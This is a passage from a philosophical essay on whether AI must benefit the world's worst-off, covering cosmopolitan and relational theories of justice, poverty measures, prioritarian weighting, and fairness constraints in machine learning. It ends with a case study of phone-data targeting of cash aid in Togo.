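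The same disagreement about baselines applies to the no-harm reading. Suppose AI leaves the poorest people slightly better off than they would be without it, but a feasible change to patent or licensing rules would have lifted many of them out of severe poverty. Nobody has harmed them if the baseline is a world without AI, but on Pogge's baseline, the people who imposed the existing rules may have harmed them.

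### Principles that do not depend on shared institutions

Simon Caney thinks that principles of justice apply even between people who share no institutions. He imagines two societies that know of each other but have no contact, one prosperous and one extremely poor. A person in the rich society has far more than a person in the poor one, although the two have the same abilities and needs and work equally hard. Caney sees nothing that entitles the richer person to more.

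Blake tests this idea by imagining that the rest of the world is perfectly just when Atlantis rises from the sea, and that every Atlantean owns a few diamonds that make them richer than average. If equality is owed to people simply because they are human, the Atlanteans must share their diamonds, and a just world has become unjust merely because richer people have appeared. Many people find this hard to believe. But no one in the example is poor. Most people would feel differently if the Atlanteans were comfortable and everyone else was starving, and a prioritarian can explain why.

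Prioritarianism and telic egalitarianism apply worldwide by default, because neither makes the importance of a person's well-being depend on nationality or shared institutions. As O'Neill explains, telic egalitarianism even applies to inequality between people alive today and Stone Age hunter-gatherers. Deontic views may not apply across borders, since they may not object to inequality between strangers like those in the Divided World.

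O'Neill proposes a middle view. He thinks inequality is bad because it stigmatises people, gives some power over others, damages self-respect and encourages servility. These effects can cross borders, but they arise only between people who have some real relationship, so not between us and the hunter-gatherers. They are usually stronger within a country than between countries. On this view, technology that brings people into closer contact can give them new egalitarian reasons to care about the inequality between them.

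Prioritarians and telic egalitarians do not need to show that AI belongs to the basic structure either. If a poor person's life improves, a prioritarian gives the improvement the same weight whether it came from an AI system, a well or a new law. But these theories mainly rank outcomes. A company could agree that the world would be better if it built a medical assistant for the poorest regions, yet deny that it has to build one. To derive Gabriel's condition from the ranking, we also need a claim about what developers owe others.

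Even if a principle of justice is global, states may still do most to implement it. In *Global Justice and the Role of the State*, Ronzoni and Valentini distinguish whether states help to justify principles of justice from whether they help to implement them. They conclude that states deserve a prominent place in theories of global justice, but that one can accept this without rejecting cosmopolitan views.

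### Does AI create the relations that justice requires?

A few countries build the leading AI models, and people almost everywhere use them. For example, a company in California might train a model that the government of a poor country uses to decide who receives food aid. Whether such cross-border use creates egalitarian duties depends on the kind of relationship it involves.

The relationship between the company and the people who need food does not seem to meet Nagel's condition. Their own government does the coercing, in the name of its own citizens. The company is a supplier, like one that sells the government computers. Blake would probably agree, since the two groups still live under different legal systems.

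However, even these restrictive views can require something for poor people abroad. If Gabriel is right about AI in major institutions, the model is part of the poor country's basic structure, so the country must use it in a way that benefits its own least advantaged citizens. If fifty governments use the model, the same applies in each country, and a developer who wants to support just institutions would have to consider poor people in all fifty. But this argument would not establish whether the worst-off in one country have priority over those in another, and it would not cover people whose governments do not use the model.

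The rules that govern AI may create a more direct relationship. Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, draw on the legal scholar Anu Bradford's account of American, European and Chinese models of digital regulation. They argue that the EU, the US and, to a lesser extent, China effectively write the rules for everyone, although other countries had little or no say. This resembles Cohen and Sabel's point about world trade. But they think international rule-making creates duties of inclusion, which are weaker than the egalitarian duties within a state. Poor countries would have a claim to a voice and to some consideration of their interests, but not necessarily to the greatest possible benefit.

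People in poor countries only partly meet Sangiovanni's test. They contribute to AI by mining minerals and labelling data, but they help make a commercial product, which Barry would call trade. They do not sustain the security and property rights of people in California in the way that fellow citizens do. A theory of fair trade may suit their situation better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Risse and Gabriel Wollner on how unequal starting points can make even voluntary exchanges unjust. A data labeller with no other source of income may accept very low pay, and fairness could require better terms, but it would not follow that AI must help the labeller's poorer neighbour.

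Darrell Moellendorf sets more demanding conditions for duties of social justice. These duties arise only among people who belong to an association that is relatively strong, largely non-voluntary, responsible for a significant part of the rules of their public lives, and under human control. AI is under human control, at least for now, but the other conditions hold only in some places. A farmer who occasionally asks a chatbot about the weather can stop using it, but a person whose bank and welfare office both rely on the same foreign model may have no real way to avoid it.

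Dependence can also be a problem in itself. Philosophers in the republican tradition object to domination, where one party has unchecked power over another. Sahebi and Formosa expect countries that cannot afford to compete in AI to rely increasingly on powerful foreign corporations. A company that can cut off a country's hospitals from its AI at will dominates them even if it never does so. The remedy would be to limit that power, for instance through enforceable contracts or alternative suppliers. Republican philosophers disagree about how much justice requires across borders. In *A normative foundation for statism*, Smith argues that freedom from domination supports the view that egalitarian duties hold only between fellow citizens.

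The table gives the most plausible result for each view. The judgments about AI are extensions of these philosophers' arguments.

| View | What creates egalitarian duties | Does AI create it across borders? | What people elsewhere could claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel | Coercion in people's own name | No | Humanitarian help |
| Blake | A shared coercive legal system | No | Help towards living in a legitimate state |
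| Sangiovanni | Jointly sustaining basic collective goods | Only slightly | A fair share of any collective goods produced globally |
| Cohen and Sabel | Different institutions create duties of different strength | Yes, through rules that countries cannot avoid | Inclusion in decisions |
| Beitz | Social and economic cooperation | Yes, as part of the world economy | A global difference principle |
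| Caney | Being human | No relationship needed | Equal opportunities worldwide |

AI therefore strengthens the case for several international duties, but it does not by itself establish a global difference principle. Anyone who already accepted Beitz's argument will think the principle applies to AI as part of the world economy, while those who accept Nagel's will not apply it globally without institutions much more like a world government.

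Views based on relationships have another drawback as a foundation for Gabriel's condition. They tend to give the strongest claims to people AI already reaches, while many of the worst-off have no internet connection. Some of them may still have a claim because a mine or a trade rule affects them. But the claim of a village with no significant connection to the AI industry must rest on something else, such as common humanity or urgent need.

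### The capabilities argument

Sahebi and Formosa base their account on the capabilities approach, which Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed. Under this approach, how well off people are depends on what they are able to do and be, rather than on their resources or income. The same resource can help one person much more than another. A free medical chatbot does little for someone who cannot read its answers, or who lives a day's walk from the nearest clinic.

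Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with others and control over one's environment. She argues that justice requires everyone to reach a threshold level of each, because a person below it cannot live with dignity. She also proposes ten principles for the global order, including that rich countries should give a substantial part of their national income to poorer ones and that multinational corporations should promote capabilities in the regions where they operate. This last principle applies directly to AI companies, whether or not they belong to any society's basic structure.

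Sahebi and Formosa argue that AI puts "downward pressure" on many of these capabilities in low- and middle-income countries. Mining can damage health and food supplies, reviewing violent material for low pay can cause trauma, and surveillance can reduce people's control over their lives. Most of the benefits go to richer countries. The people affected may already be near or below a threshold, so Sahebi and Formosa conclude that AI raises serious issues of global justice.

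An advantage of the argument is that we can use it to explain what is wrong without settling the dispute between Nagel and Beitz. Its weak point is the phrase "downward pressure". A mine may worsen people's health while an AI-supported clinic improves it, and we need to know the combined effect before we can say whether AI has pushed anyone below a threshold. Sahebi and Formosa acknowledge that they cover relatively few benefits and harms, that they chose cases where the implications for justice are clearest, and that thresholds are hard to determine. They also note that some of the harms, especially those from mining, apply equally to smartphones and fridges. Their cases are good evidence that particular practices are unjust, but they cannot show that AI as a whole makes the worst-off worse off.

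Nussbaum, however, would not accept every trade between harms and benefits. She treats capabilities as separate requirements, so better health care would not make up for a surveillance system that leaves people with too little control over their lives. Her approach is stricter in one way than any rule that combines each person's well-being into a single number, because under hers a system could raise the overall well-being of the poorest people and still be unjust to them.

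In another way, the approach demands less than Gabriel's strong principle. The threshold works like the floor that most groups chose in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, in that it no longer requires further benefits for whoever is worst off once everyone has reached it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's claim that everyone is owed a significant material benefit from advanced technology is similar in this respect. Neither proposal requires a global difference principle, but both would require far more for the world's poorest people than Nagel's humanitarian duties while many of them remain below the threshold. Sahebi and Formosa recommend that developers assess a system's effects on capabilities before releasing it in areas such as health care and education, and that governments invest in AI for languages with little training data.

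## Who are the worst-off people, and how would a benefit to them be measured?

To judge whether an AI system benefits the worst-off, we have to decide who they are and what their lives would have been like otherwise. People who agree about a system's effects can still disagree about whether it benefits the worst-off because they make these decisions differently.

### Two counts of the world's poor

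Income is the most familiar measure of how badly off people are. The World Bank (2026) defines extreme poverty as living on less than $3.00 per person per day, adjusted for price differences between countries in 2021. About 811 million people, or one in ten, are below that line in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026). Mahler's *Extreme Poverty* (2026) associates living on so little with unmet needs for food and shelter.

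Where to draw the poverty line is a judgment. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains that when the World Bank raised the line from $2.15 to $3 a day in June 2025, it added 125 million people to the count of the poor, although nobody had become poorer. At $8.30 a day, the count rises to 3.7 billion, nearly half of humanity. An AI system that helps a street vendor who lives on $5 a day would be helping the poor only by the $8.30 line.

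The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and researchers at Oxford instead measure poverty by what households lack, using an index of ten indicators. Undernourishment, the death of a child, too little schooling and a child out of school each count for a sixth of the total score. Cooking with wood, dung or charcoal, poor sanitation, unsafe water, no electricity, bad housing and few possessions each count for an eighteenth. A household is poor if its deprivations add up to at least a third. A family with an undernourished child that also cooks with charcoal, shares a toilet with neighbours and has no electricity scores exactly a third, so it counts as poor.

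UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries live in poor households. That is almost 400 million more than the World Bank counts as living on less than $3 a day, so several hundred million people are poor on the index but live above that line. The index's total has risen by 51.5 million since the last update, the first increase since the index began in 2010. But WAM's *Rise in poverty is ‘a wake-up call for the world’* (2026) attributes nearly 16 million of the increase to new population estimates for countries without a new survey.

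The two measures classify many households differently, but a developer who wanted to reach very poor people would end up working in many of the same regions using either one. Just over half of the people who are poor on the index live in Sub-Saharan Africa, and more than eight in ten live in the countryside. The World Bank expects that by 2030, 87% of the extreme poor will live in Sub-Saharan Africa, in fragile and conflict-affected places, or in both.

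### Four people, four measures

The choice of measure matters more when we compare individuals. Imagine four people. A healthy farmer lives on $2 a day but owns land and has full civil rights. A maid lives on $6 a day, but her employer keeps her passport and never lets her go out alone. A man who cannot walk lives on $9 a day in a town without ramps or wheelchairs. A three-year-old girl lives with her loving family on $5 a day per person, but she will die of malaria next year.

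| Measure | What it compares | Worst-off of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Money or consumption | The farmer |
| Primary goods | Resources, liberties and the social conditions for self-respect | Probably the maid |
| Capabilities | What people are able to do and be | The maid, the man or the girl, depending on the weights |
| Lifetime well-being | How well a whole life goes | The girl |

Primary goods have the advantage that officials can check most of them without judging how well anyone's life is going. But the man who cannot walk, who has full legal rights and more money than the other three, can do much less with that money and those rights than the farmer can with his. A measure based on capabilities would count this difference.

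Capabilities are hard to combine into a single measure. The girl, the man and the maid each fall short on something in Nussbaum's list, but the list has no weights for comparing one shortfall with another. UNDP's index does have weights for the things it covers. For instance, the death of a child counts three times as much as having no electricity, though it is hard to see why the right number is three rather than thirty.

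### Hard times and hard lives

Prioritarians usually apply their formula to well-being over a whole life, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The girl is then the worst-off of the four, even if she is happy today, because her life will be so short. But looking only at lifetimes would be harsh on an 80-year-old who has lived well and is now in severe pain.

In 2014 guidance described by Adler and Norheim, a World Health Organization group recommended giving priority both to people who will be worse off over their lifetimes and to those who are badly off now. The group counted people with the heaviest individual burden of disease as worse off, along with those who are poorest or otherwise disadvantaged.

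Counting whole lives also creates a problem for the greatest-benefit reading. Some of the worst lives are already over, and no AI system can improve them. If we included them, every design would leave the worst-off at the same level, so the requirement has to be limited to people whose lives a system could still affect.

### Why asking people is not enough

Poor people's own reports may not fully show how badly off they are. If they have adapted their preferences to hardship, as Sen warned, data on what they want will understate what they need.

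Equivalent income, a measure that many economists use, is the income that, combined with good health, would be just as good for a person as their actual situation. Take two women who each live on $1,000 a year and have the same painful illness. One would give up $600 a year for a cure, so her equivalent income is $400. The other has been ill since childhood, like most people she knows, and would give up only $100. Her equivalent income is $900, which makes her look more than twice as well off, although both women have the same income and illness.

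User ratings of AI systems could mislead developers in the same way. Someone who has never seen a doctor may be delighted with a mediocre AI medical assistant, while a richer user complains about small faults. A developer who worked on whatever got the lowest ratings would then mostly improve the service for richer users.

Outsiders who correct for this by discounting what poor people say may impose their own idea of a good life. Adler and Norheim mention using well-informed or "laundered" preferences, but someone has to decide what to remove. A reasonable compromise is to use facts such as nutrition and child deaths to judge how much people need, and to ask them which of these needs they want help with first.

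### Individuals, households and countries

Nobody could identify the single worst-off person on Earth, so in practice we have to measure benefits to a group. How we define the group can distort the result. Suppose three people live on $1, $2 and $2.90 a day, and an AI system raises the third to $3.10. Nobody has lost anything, but average consumption among people below the $3 line falls from $1.97 to $1.50, because the person who gained has left the group.

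The global figures are affected in a similar way. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* reports that average consumption worldwide rose by about 70% between 1990 and 2026, but by only 10%, to $1.95 a day, among people in extreme poverty. By the World Bank's count, the number of extremely poor people fell from about 2.3 billion to 811 million over the same period, so many of those who gained most are missing from the second average. The figures show that people at the bottom now live little better than people at the bottom did in 1990, not that the people who were poor in 1990 gained only 10%. An egalitarian would add that the gap between the extreme poor and the average person has grown from about $11 a day to $20.

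We can measure a benefit to the worst-off by choosing a group in advance and following the same people, or by comparing the poorest tenth of the population at two times, whoever they are. The results can differ. If AI makes the poorest village comfortable but ruins its slightly richer neighbour, the people we followed have gained, but the poorest tenth may be no better off than before. Applying maximin or the prioritarian sum requires the second method, because neither depends on which person is at which level.

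The larger the unit being measured, the more deprivation it can hide. UNDP's index counts a whole household as passing its schooling indicator if one member has six years of schooling, so a woman who never went to school may not be counted as deprived on that indicator if her husband did. Countries are an even cruder unit. More than a third of the extreme poor live in countries with high inequality, where average income can easily rise without benefiting them.

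### How much is a dollar to a poor person worth?

Prioritarians have two reasons to favor giving money to the poor. An extra dollar adds more to a poor person's well-being than to a rich person's, and prioritarians also give extra weight to gains in well-being for people who are worse off. A numerical example shows how much each reason contributes to the case.

If well-being is the natural logarithm of annual income, the good done by a small increase is inversely proportional to income, so an extra dollar does 50 times as much good for a person on $1,000 a year as for a person on $50,000. A utilitarian would use this ratio without adjusting it.

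A prioritarian also has to choose the income at which well-being is zero. If it is $200, the poorer person's well-being is ln(1,000/200), or 1.61, and the richer person's is ln(50,000/200), or 5.52. The richer person's well-being is then 3.43 times the poorer person's. If the priority function *g* is the square root (γ = 0.5), each unit of well-being counts √3.43, or about 1.85, times as much for the poorer person. The extra dollar therefore has about 93 times (50 × 1.85) as much moral value if it goes to the poorer person.

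Adler and Treich give the general formula. For a poorer person with income *c₁*, a richer person with income *c₂* and a zero point of *c₀*, the ratio is (*c₂*/*c₁*) × (ln(*c₂*/*c₀*) / ln(*c₁*/*c₀*))^γ. The table applies it to the same two people.

| Income at zero well-being | γ = 0 (utilitarian) | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 50 | 93 | 172 | 588 |
| $500 | 50 | 129 | 332 | 2,207 |
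| $900 | 50 | 309 | 1,906 | about 72,700 |

The zero point matters so much because priority becomes absolute as a person's income approaches it. Adler and Treich suggest setting it no higher than the lowest income on which someone can stay alive, though they accept that this is debatable. The formula also cannot rank outcomes in which anyone is below the zero point. With a zero point of $900, it could not rank any outcome that includes someone living on about $710 a year, the average consumption of the extreme poor.

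With γ at 0.5 and zero at $200, most of the factor of 93 comes from the diminishing value of money, which contributes a factor of 50. But many of AI's benefits are not money. If a tutoring system improves two children's lives by the same amount, only the remaining factor of 1.85 applies. Applying the full 93 to a gain already measured in well-being would wrongly adjust it for the diminishing value of money.

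### Choosing the strength of priority

γ is a moral parameter, so no experiment can discover its correct value. One way to choose it is to ask how large a gain to one person would be as valuable as a small gain of one unit to someone with a quarter of that person's well-being. The formula gives 4^γ units, so someone who answers three units should use a γ of about 0.8.

Adler and Treich warn against taking γ from studies of how people gamble with their own money. Such studies can help estimate how a person's well-being depends on income, which the logarithm represents here, but they do not show how much one person's well-being should count against another's.

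Economists also survey and run experiments with the public, sometimes asking people to imagine that they are planning for a whole society or to choose from behind a veil of ignorance. According to Adler and Norheim, this research does not find broad support for the Pigou-Dalton axiom, which separates prioritarians from utilitarians. Other researchers work backwards from tax laws to the priorities that would justify them. But governments' choices also reflect self-interest, and Adler and Treich point out that we cannot infer what a government ought to value from what it does.

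Such evidence is more useful for judging whether a policy could win support than for justifying a particular value of γ. The studies in *Prioritarianism in Practice* generally compare utilitarian and prioritarian results, and the tax simulations try several strengths of priority. AI developers could do the same, and if one design comes out best for every plausible γ, they do not need to agree on which γ is right.

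### Compared with what?

Whether a system has benefited anyone depends on the baseline we choose, even if we can measure well-being perfectly. Suppose the poorest children in a country have a well-being score of 20. The government planned to hire more teachers, which would have raised their score to 23 in five years, but it buys an AI tutor instead, and they reach only 22. A version designed to assist teachers would have raised them to 26. In another country, drought is making the poorest farmers worse off. Their score would fall from 20 to 17 without an AI forecasting system but only to 19 with it, and no feasible design would do better.

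| | Level with the system | Better than the present (20)? | Better than without the system? | As good as the best feasible design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | 22 | Yes | No (23) | No (26) |
| Drought forecasts | 19 | No | Yes (17) | Yes (19) |

Comparing the result with the present gives the wrong answer in both cases, because it attributes progress that would have happened anyway to the tutor and harm caused by the drought to the forecasts. People normally use the middle comparison when they talk about a benefit. The last comparison belongs to the greatest-benefit reading.

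The choice of baseline can greatly change how we assess changes in poverty. By the World Bank's figures, the number of extremely poor people fell from 824 million in 2024 to 811 million in 2026, which looks like slow progress. But if poverty had kept falling as it did from 2000 to 2013, there would now be 243 million fewer poor people. That baseline is demanding, since much of the earlier fall came from rapid growth in China and India, where far fewer people are still extremely poor.

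Evaluators can often estimate what would have happened without a particular system by running a randomised trial, in which some villages get the system and others do not. Global poverty totals are too coarse for this. The World Bank's estimate of the number of people in poverty in 2024 fell by 22.5 million between March and September 2026 just because of new and revised data, so a system that had lifted five million people out of poverty would not stand out. A trial of two versions can also show which helps more, but not whether an untested third would have been better. A trial in a few villages also cannot capture effects elsewhere, such as lost jobs in another country.

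Trials cannot measure benefits against the broadest baseline, a world without any AI. We cannot observe such a world, and guesses about it depend on assumptions about what people would have done with the money, electricity and talent that now go into AI.

### One system, one developer or all of AI

Gabriel's condition is about "AI", which could mean one system, everything a developer makes, or the technology as a whole. If it applied to each system separately, a chess program would be misaligned because it does nothing for the very poor, a conclusion few people would accept.

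Assessing systems one at a time can also hide their combined effect. Suppose two companies each offer a free health assistant. Either assistant alone would raise the poorest people from 20 to 22, and having both adds nothing. Removing one would leave the poorest at 22, so neither passes the some-benefit reading on its own, even though together they produce the whole gain. Separate assessments can also hide harms. If either of two products would have put the same data labellers out of work, each company can truthfully say that its product made no difference. Evaluators could avoid this by assessing the products together and dividing the result between them, which would credit each health assistant with one point.

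Evaluators would also have to decide what counts as part of an AI system. If it includes the mining and data labour that Sahebi and Formosa describe, a health assistant might help patients in one poor country and harm miners in another. Because many models run on the same kinds of chips, evaluators would have to divide responsibility for the harm to miners among those models.

Assessing the whole technology avoids having to divide its effects among individual systems. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) does this for developing economies, covering the likely gains from AI, its risks and what is holding firms and governments back. Governments need assessments on this scale, but such assessments are a poor test of alignment because every system would pass or fail together, so a careless developer would make a careful one fail too.

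The some-benefit reading is more workable if it applies to everything a developer makes. A company could then satisfy it by selling an expensive coding tool and using part of the profit to run a free medical assistant in Chichewa. The no-harm reading makes more sense for each system separately. Otherwise the company could release a lending system that traps poor borrowers in debt and point to the patients its medical assistant had helped.

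## How can priority for the worst-off be built into systems that predict and allocate?

Banks use machine learning to decide who gets a loan, hospitals use it to decide which patients to see first, and governments use it to decide who receives aid. Designers already have to choose a quantity for such a system to maximise or minimise, so they can build in priority for the worst-off by choosing a different quantity.

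Priority for the worst-off can be built into both what a system predicts and the rule it uses to allocate. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, distinguish predicting something about people from deciding what to give them. An employment agency with too few places on its support programmes, for example, might predict who will still be out of work in six months and then apply a rule that assigns the places. With an egalitarian rule, the agency would eventually serve all jobseekers equally. With a sufficientarian rule, it would concentrate on people whose resources fall below a threshold, and with a prioritarian rule, on those in the greatest hardship. The rule also affects what the agency should predict, because a jobseeker with a rich family may stay unemployed for a long time without much hardship.

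Most research on fairness in machine learning compares how a system treats different groups, often by counting the mistakes it makes about each. Kuppler and colleagues argue that a popular family of measures, based on equality of opportunity, makes sense when people should get what they deserve, but not when the aim is equality, sufficiency or priority for the worse off.

### Four formulas for groups

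*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) turns the main principles into formulas. The framework reappears in Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). Designers start by deciding how much each possible decision benefits or harms a person, which groups to compare, and which people have equal claims. Let *U₁* and *U₂* be the average benefits that people with equal claims can expect in groups 1 and 2.

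- Parity (egalitarian): *U₁* = *U₂*.
- Maximin: choose the decision rule that makes the smaller of *U₁* and *U₂* as large as possible.
- Weighted sum (prioritarian): choose the decision rule with the highest *k* × *U*(worse-off group) + *U*(better-off group), where *k* is greater than 1.
- Minimum (sufficientarian): *U₁* and *U₂* must both reach a threshold *t*.

The best-known fairness measures are all versions of parity. Demographic parity requires a bank to approve the same share of applicants from each group. Equality of opportunity requires it to approve the same share of those in each group who would repay. Baumann and colleagues point out that a bank using the second measure assumes that a loan is worth the same to everyone and that only people who would repay have a claim to one. The measure also leaves out what happens to borrowers who default.

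The weighted sum is closer to a generalized Gini rule than to the prioritarian sum that philosophers defend, because its weights depend on rank. With *k* = 2, a gain to the worse-off group counts double whether its members are starving or only slightly poorer than the others. The formula also counts a group of a thousand people as heavily as a group of a million, and gives a destitute person no extra weight if the rest of their group is rich. A designer could avoid these problems by estimating each person's well-being, applying the priority function *g* and adding up the results, but good estimates are much harder to get than group labels.

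### Training for the group with the highest loss

A designer can also build a worst-group rule into a predictive model's training. Training normally reduces the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. If 5% of a bank's past borrowers live in villages, they count for only 5% of that average, so a model can have a low average loss while predicting badly for villagers. Minimax training instead tries to make the highest group loss as low as possible, which is the equivalent of maximin for losses rather than benefits.

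One widely used method is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2019.

1. Divide the training examples into groups and give each group the same weight.
2. Calculate each group's average loss under the current model.
3. Multiply each group's weight by *e*^(*η* × loss), where *η* (eta) controls how fast the weights change. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
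4. Adjust the model slightly to reduce the weighted sum of the losses.
5. Go back to step 2 and repeat many times.

Suppose the loss is 0.2 for city borrowers and 0.6 for villagers, and *η* is 1. Both weights start at 0.5. After the first round, the villagers' weight rises to 0.60 and the city borrowers' falls to 0.40, so the next adjustment to the model does more to help villagers. If the losses are then 0.25 and 0.5, the villagers' weight rises again, to 0.66, because they still have the higher loss. If the city borrowers' loss becomes higher, the weights start to move back.

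Large neural networks make this harder because they can memorise their training examples. Every group's training loss then falls close to zero, so the group weights have little to respond to, even though the model may still make many more mistakes about new villagers than about new city borrowers. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO worked much better when they also kept the network from fitting its training data too closely. Training on equal numbers of examples from each group is simpler and can protect a small group about as well.

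Group DRO also requires designers to define the groups, and it cannot help poor villagers if borrowers are sorted only by sex. The group with the highest loss may not be poor. A fraud detector might make most of its mistakes about rich customers with unusual spending, and group DRO would then concentrate on them. Designers can use the same weighting to train language models on human feedback, with groups of raters in place of borrowers, but they must again choose which groups to use.

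### When parity makes people worse off

Suppose a system that reads scans misses cancer in 10% of the sick people in group A and 20% of those in group B. Suppose also that false alarms must stay at their present level in each group, since otherwise the system could find every case by flagging everyone. If the designers cannot lower group B's rate to 10%, the easiest way to achieve parity is to miss 20% in both groups. Ten more of every hundred sick people in group A would then go undiagnosed, and nobody in group B would benefit.

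Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in 2023 that methods for enforcing parity often level down in this way, reducing harm to some groups but increasing it for others. Philosophers had long raised the levelling down objection against egalitarianism, usually with imaginary cases, but here levelling down could mean more missed cancers in real patients. The thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* also identifies cases where constraints meant to increase fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

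A worst-group rule might instead lead to a system that misses 12% of cases in group A and 18% in group B. Group A still loses something, but now group B gains. If both groups contain the same number of sick people, the total number of missed cases stays the same, so a weighted sum favours the change for any *k* above 1. If no further change could get group B's rate below 18%, the worst-group rule allows the remaining gap of six points.

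Taken literally, though, that rule also permits some levelling down. If a system misses 18% of group B, the rule treats missing 12% of group A as no better than missing 18%. Leximin avoids this by breaking the tie in favour of group A.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell proposed a different remedy, called levelling up. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024), which Mittelstadt and Russell also worked on, expresses it as a constraint: harm to each group must not exceed a limit, *h*, and within that limit the system should make as few mistakes overall as possible. In the cancer example, a limit of 18% would rule out the original system and a limit of 20% would allow it. This is a sufficientarian rule, so it gives group B no further priority once its rate is within the limit. Doctors, patients and designers would still have to agree on *h*, much as the participants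 in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments had to agree on an income floor.

The objection to parity is weaker when there is a fixed amount to hand out. Suppose a hospital has a limited number of follow-up appointments, and giving a group more of them always finds more of its cancers. Goethals and colleagues prove that the allocation with the lowest possible worst-group harm then leaves all groups with equal harm. If group A were doing better than group B, the hospital could help B by moving appointments from A until their rates of missed cancers were equal. For example, suppose each group has a hundred sick people, the two rates average 15%, and each appointment moved misses one more case in A and finds one more in B. Both groups would end up at 15%. Parity and maximin therefore lead to the same allocation when every appointment is used. Parity would involve levelling down only if the hospital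 left appointments empty to keep the groups equal.

The last appointments moved to group B may find fewer cancers than they would have found in group A. The result is still fair by the maximin standard, but more people go undiagnosed overall. Goethals and colleagues find that this loss is usually small when the hospital can see either very few people or nearly everyone, at least for measures such as accuracy. With very few appointments, there are few to move, and with enough for nearly everyone, the hospital will already have found most of the cases in both groups.

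Another reply is that designers should collect better data on group B instead of making the system worse for group A. That is often right, but Baumann and colleagues observe that better data would reflect inequalities in society, so parity might still require someone to make a sacrifice. They suggest that designers could combine parity with a guarantee that no group falls below the level it would have reached without any fairness rule. This excludes levelling down by definition. But if the designers cannot get group B below 18%, no system can satisfy both demands, and they need another rule to choose among the possible systems.

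Some egalitarians would say that parity is about more than the distribution of benefits. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, argues that most of the research implicitly appeals to distributive equality and that fairness also requires relational equality, which means people relating to one another as equals. Relational equality explains well why it is wrong for a police system to stop innocent members of one ethnic group more often, since the stops mark them out as suspects. It gives much less support to parity in the cancer example, because missing more tumours in group A would not improve how anyone treats group B.

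*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) gives parity a more modest role. It argues that real systems never perfectly achieve the distribution they aim for, whether equality, sufficiency or maximin, and that fairness metrics concern how far they fall short. An aid programme for everyone below a poverty line could then compare how often it misses poor women and poor men, without assuming that women and men should receive the same amount overall. I think this is the best use for parity because it helps designers find out whom their system is failing and leaves open what they should do about it.

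### Cash aid in Togo

The government of Togo, in West Africa, faced this kind of problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020 it launched an emergency cash programme called Novissi, which at first paid informal workers such as vendors and taxi drivers in and around the capital. Later that year, it wanted to work with the charity GiveDirectly to extend the programme to the rural poor, but it had no register of household incomes, and its last census, from 2011, had not asked about wealth. It also had only enough money for about 29% of the people who registered in the eligible areas.

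Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they helped Togo's government target aid. They began with other researchers' satellite-based estimates of wealth in each 2.4-kilometre square of the country. The government used these estimates to select the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas.

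The team then estimated how poor each phone user in those cantons was. In September 2020, they surveyed 8,915 phone users about their households and matched the answers to records from Togo's two phone companies. Such records show who called whom, when, for how long and through which phone tower (*Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, 2024). The team calculated hundreds of features for each person from calls, texts, data use and mobile-money payments, then trained a model to predict poverty from them. Where people made their calls mattered most. Predictions from location alone had a correlation of 0.35 with the survey's measure of poverty, and adding all the other features raised this only to 0.41.

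The model was meant to put the poorest people first, so the main test was how many of them it missed. The table shows the share of the poorest 29% that each method would have missed in the rural programme and in a simulated nationwide programme.

| Method of choosing recipients | Rural programme | National simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (large districts) | 61% | 55% |
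| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Index of household possessions | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty score | No data | 40% |
| Proxy means test | No data | 37% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

The model was the best option the government had for the rural programme, although it still missed more than half of the people it was meant to identify. It reduced these errors by 13% to 21% compared with choosing recipients by prefecture or canton. (*Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, gives 4% to 21% for the rural programme, but the 4% comes from the national simulation.) If Togo had had a recent and complete register of households, it could have done better with a proxy means test, which uses questions about possessions and family members.

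The rural results also depend on an uncertain measure of who was poor. The phone survey did not record what people consumed, so the team treated a proxy means test as the true measure of poverty, although it explains only about 48% of the variation in consumption. The 53% figure is therefore based on comparing one estimate of poverty with another. In the national simulation, where the team had data on actual consumption, the model's advantage over geographic targeting was smaller, and choosing by occupation did slightly better than the model.

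Many of those counted as mistaken recipients were poor too. More than half of Togo's people live below the international poverty line, and the cut-off for the poorest 29% was about $1.18 a day. Paying someone who lives on $1.30 a day instead of someone who lives on $1.10 is a much less serious mistake than paying a rich trader, though each counts as one error.

### Who was missed

People needed a SIM card and access to a phone to receive the money. In the 2018–2019 national survey, 71% of rural men owned a phone, but only 33% of rural women did. People could share a phone, and ownership had probably risen by the time of the rural programme. But those left out were probably poorer than average. Households in the survey that gave a phone number consumed $2.56 per person per day, compared with $1.75 for those that did not.

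Recipients also had to be registered voters, know about the programme and enter their details by phone, which required basic reading and took four attempts on average. About 40% of voters in the eligible areas tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded. If these rates applied equally to the poorest people, and the model selected 47% of those who registered, only about 14% of the poorest voters would have received money. In addition, 27% of registrations matched no phone records from earlier months, probably because people had bought new SIM cards or rarely used their old ones.

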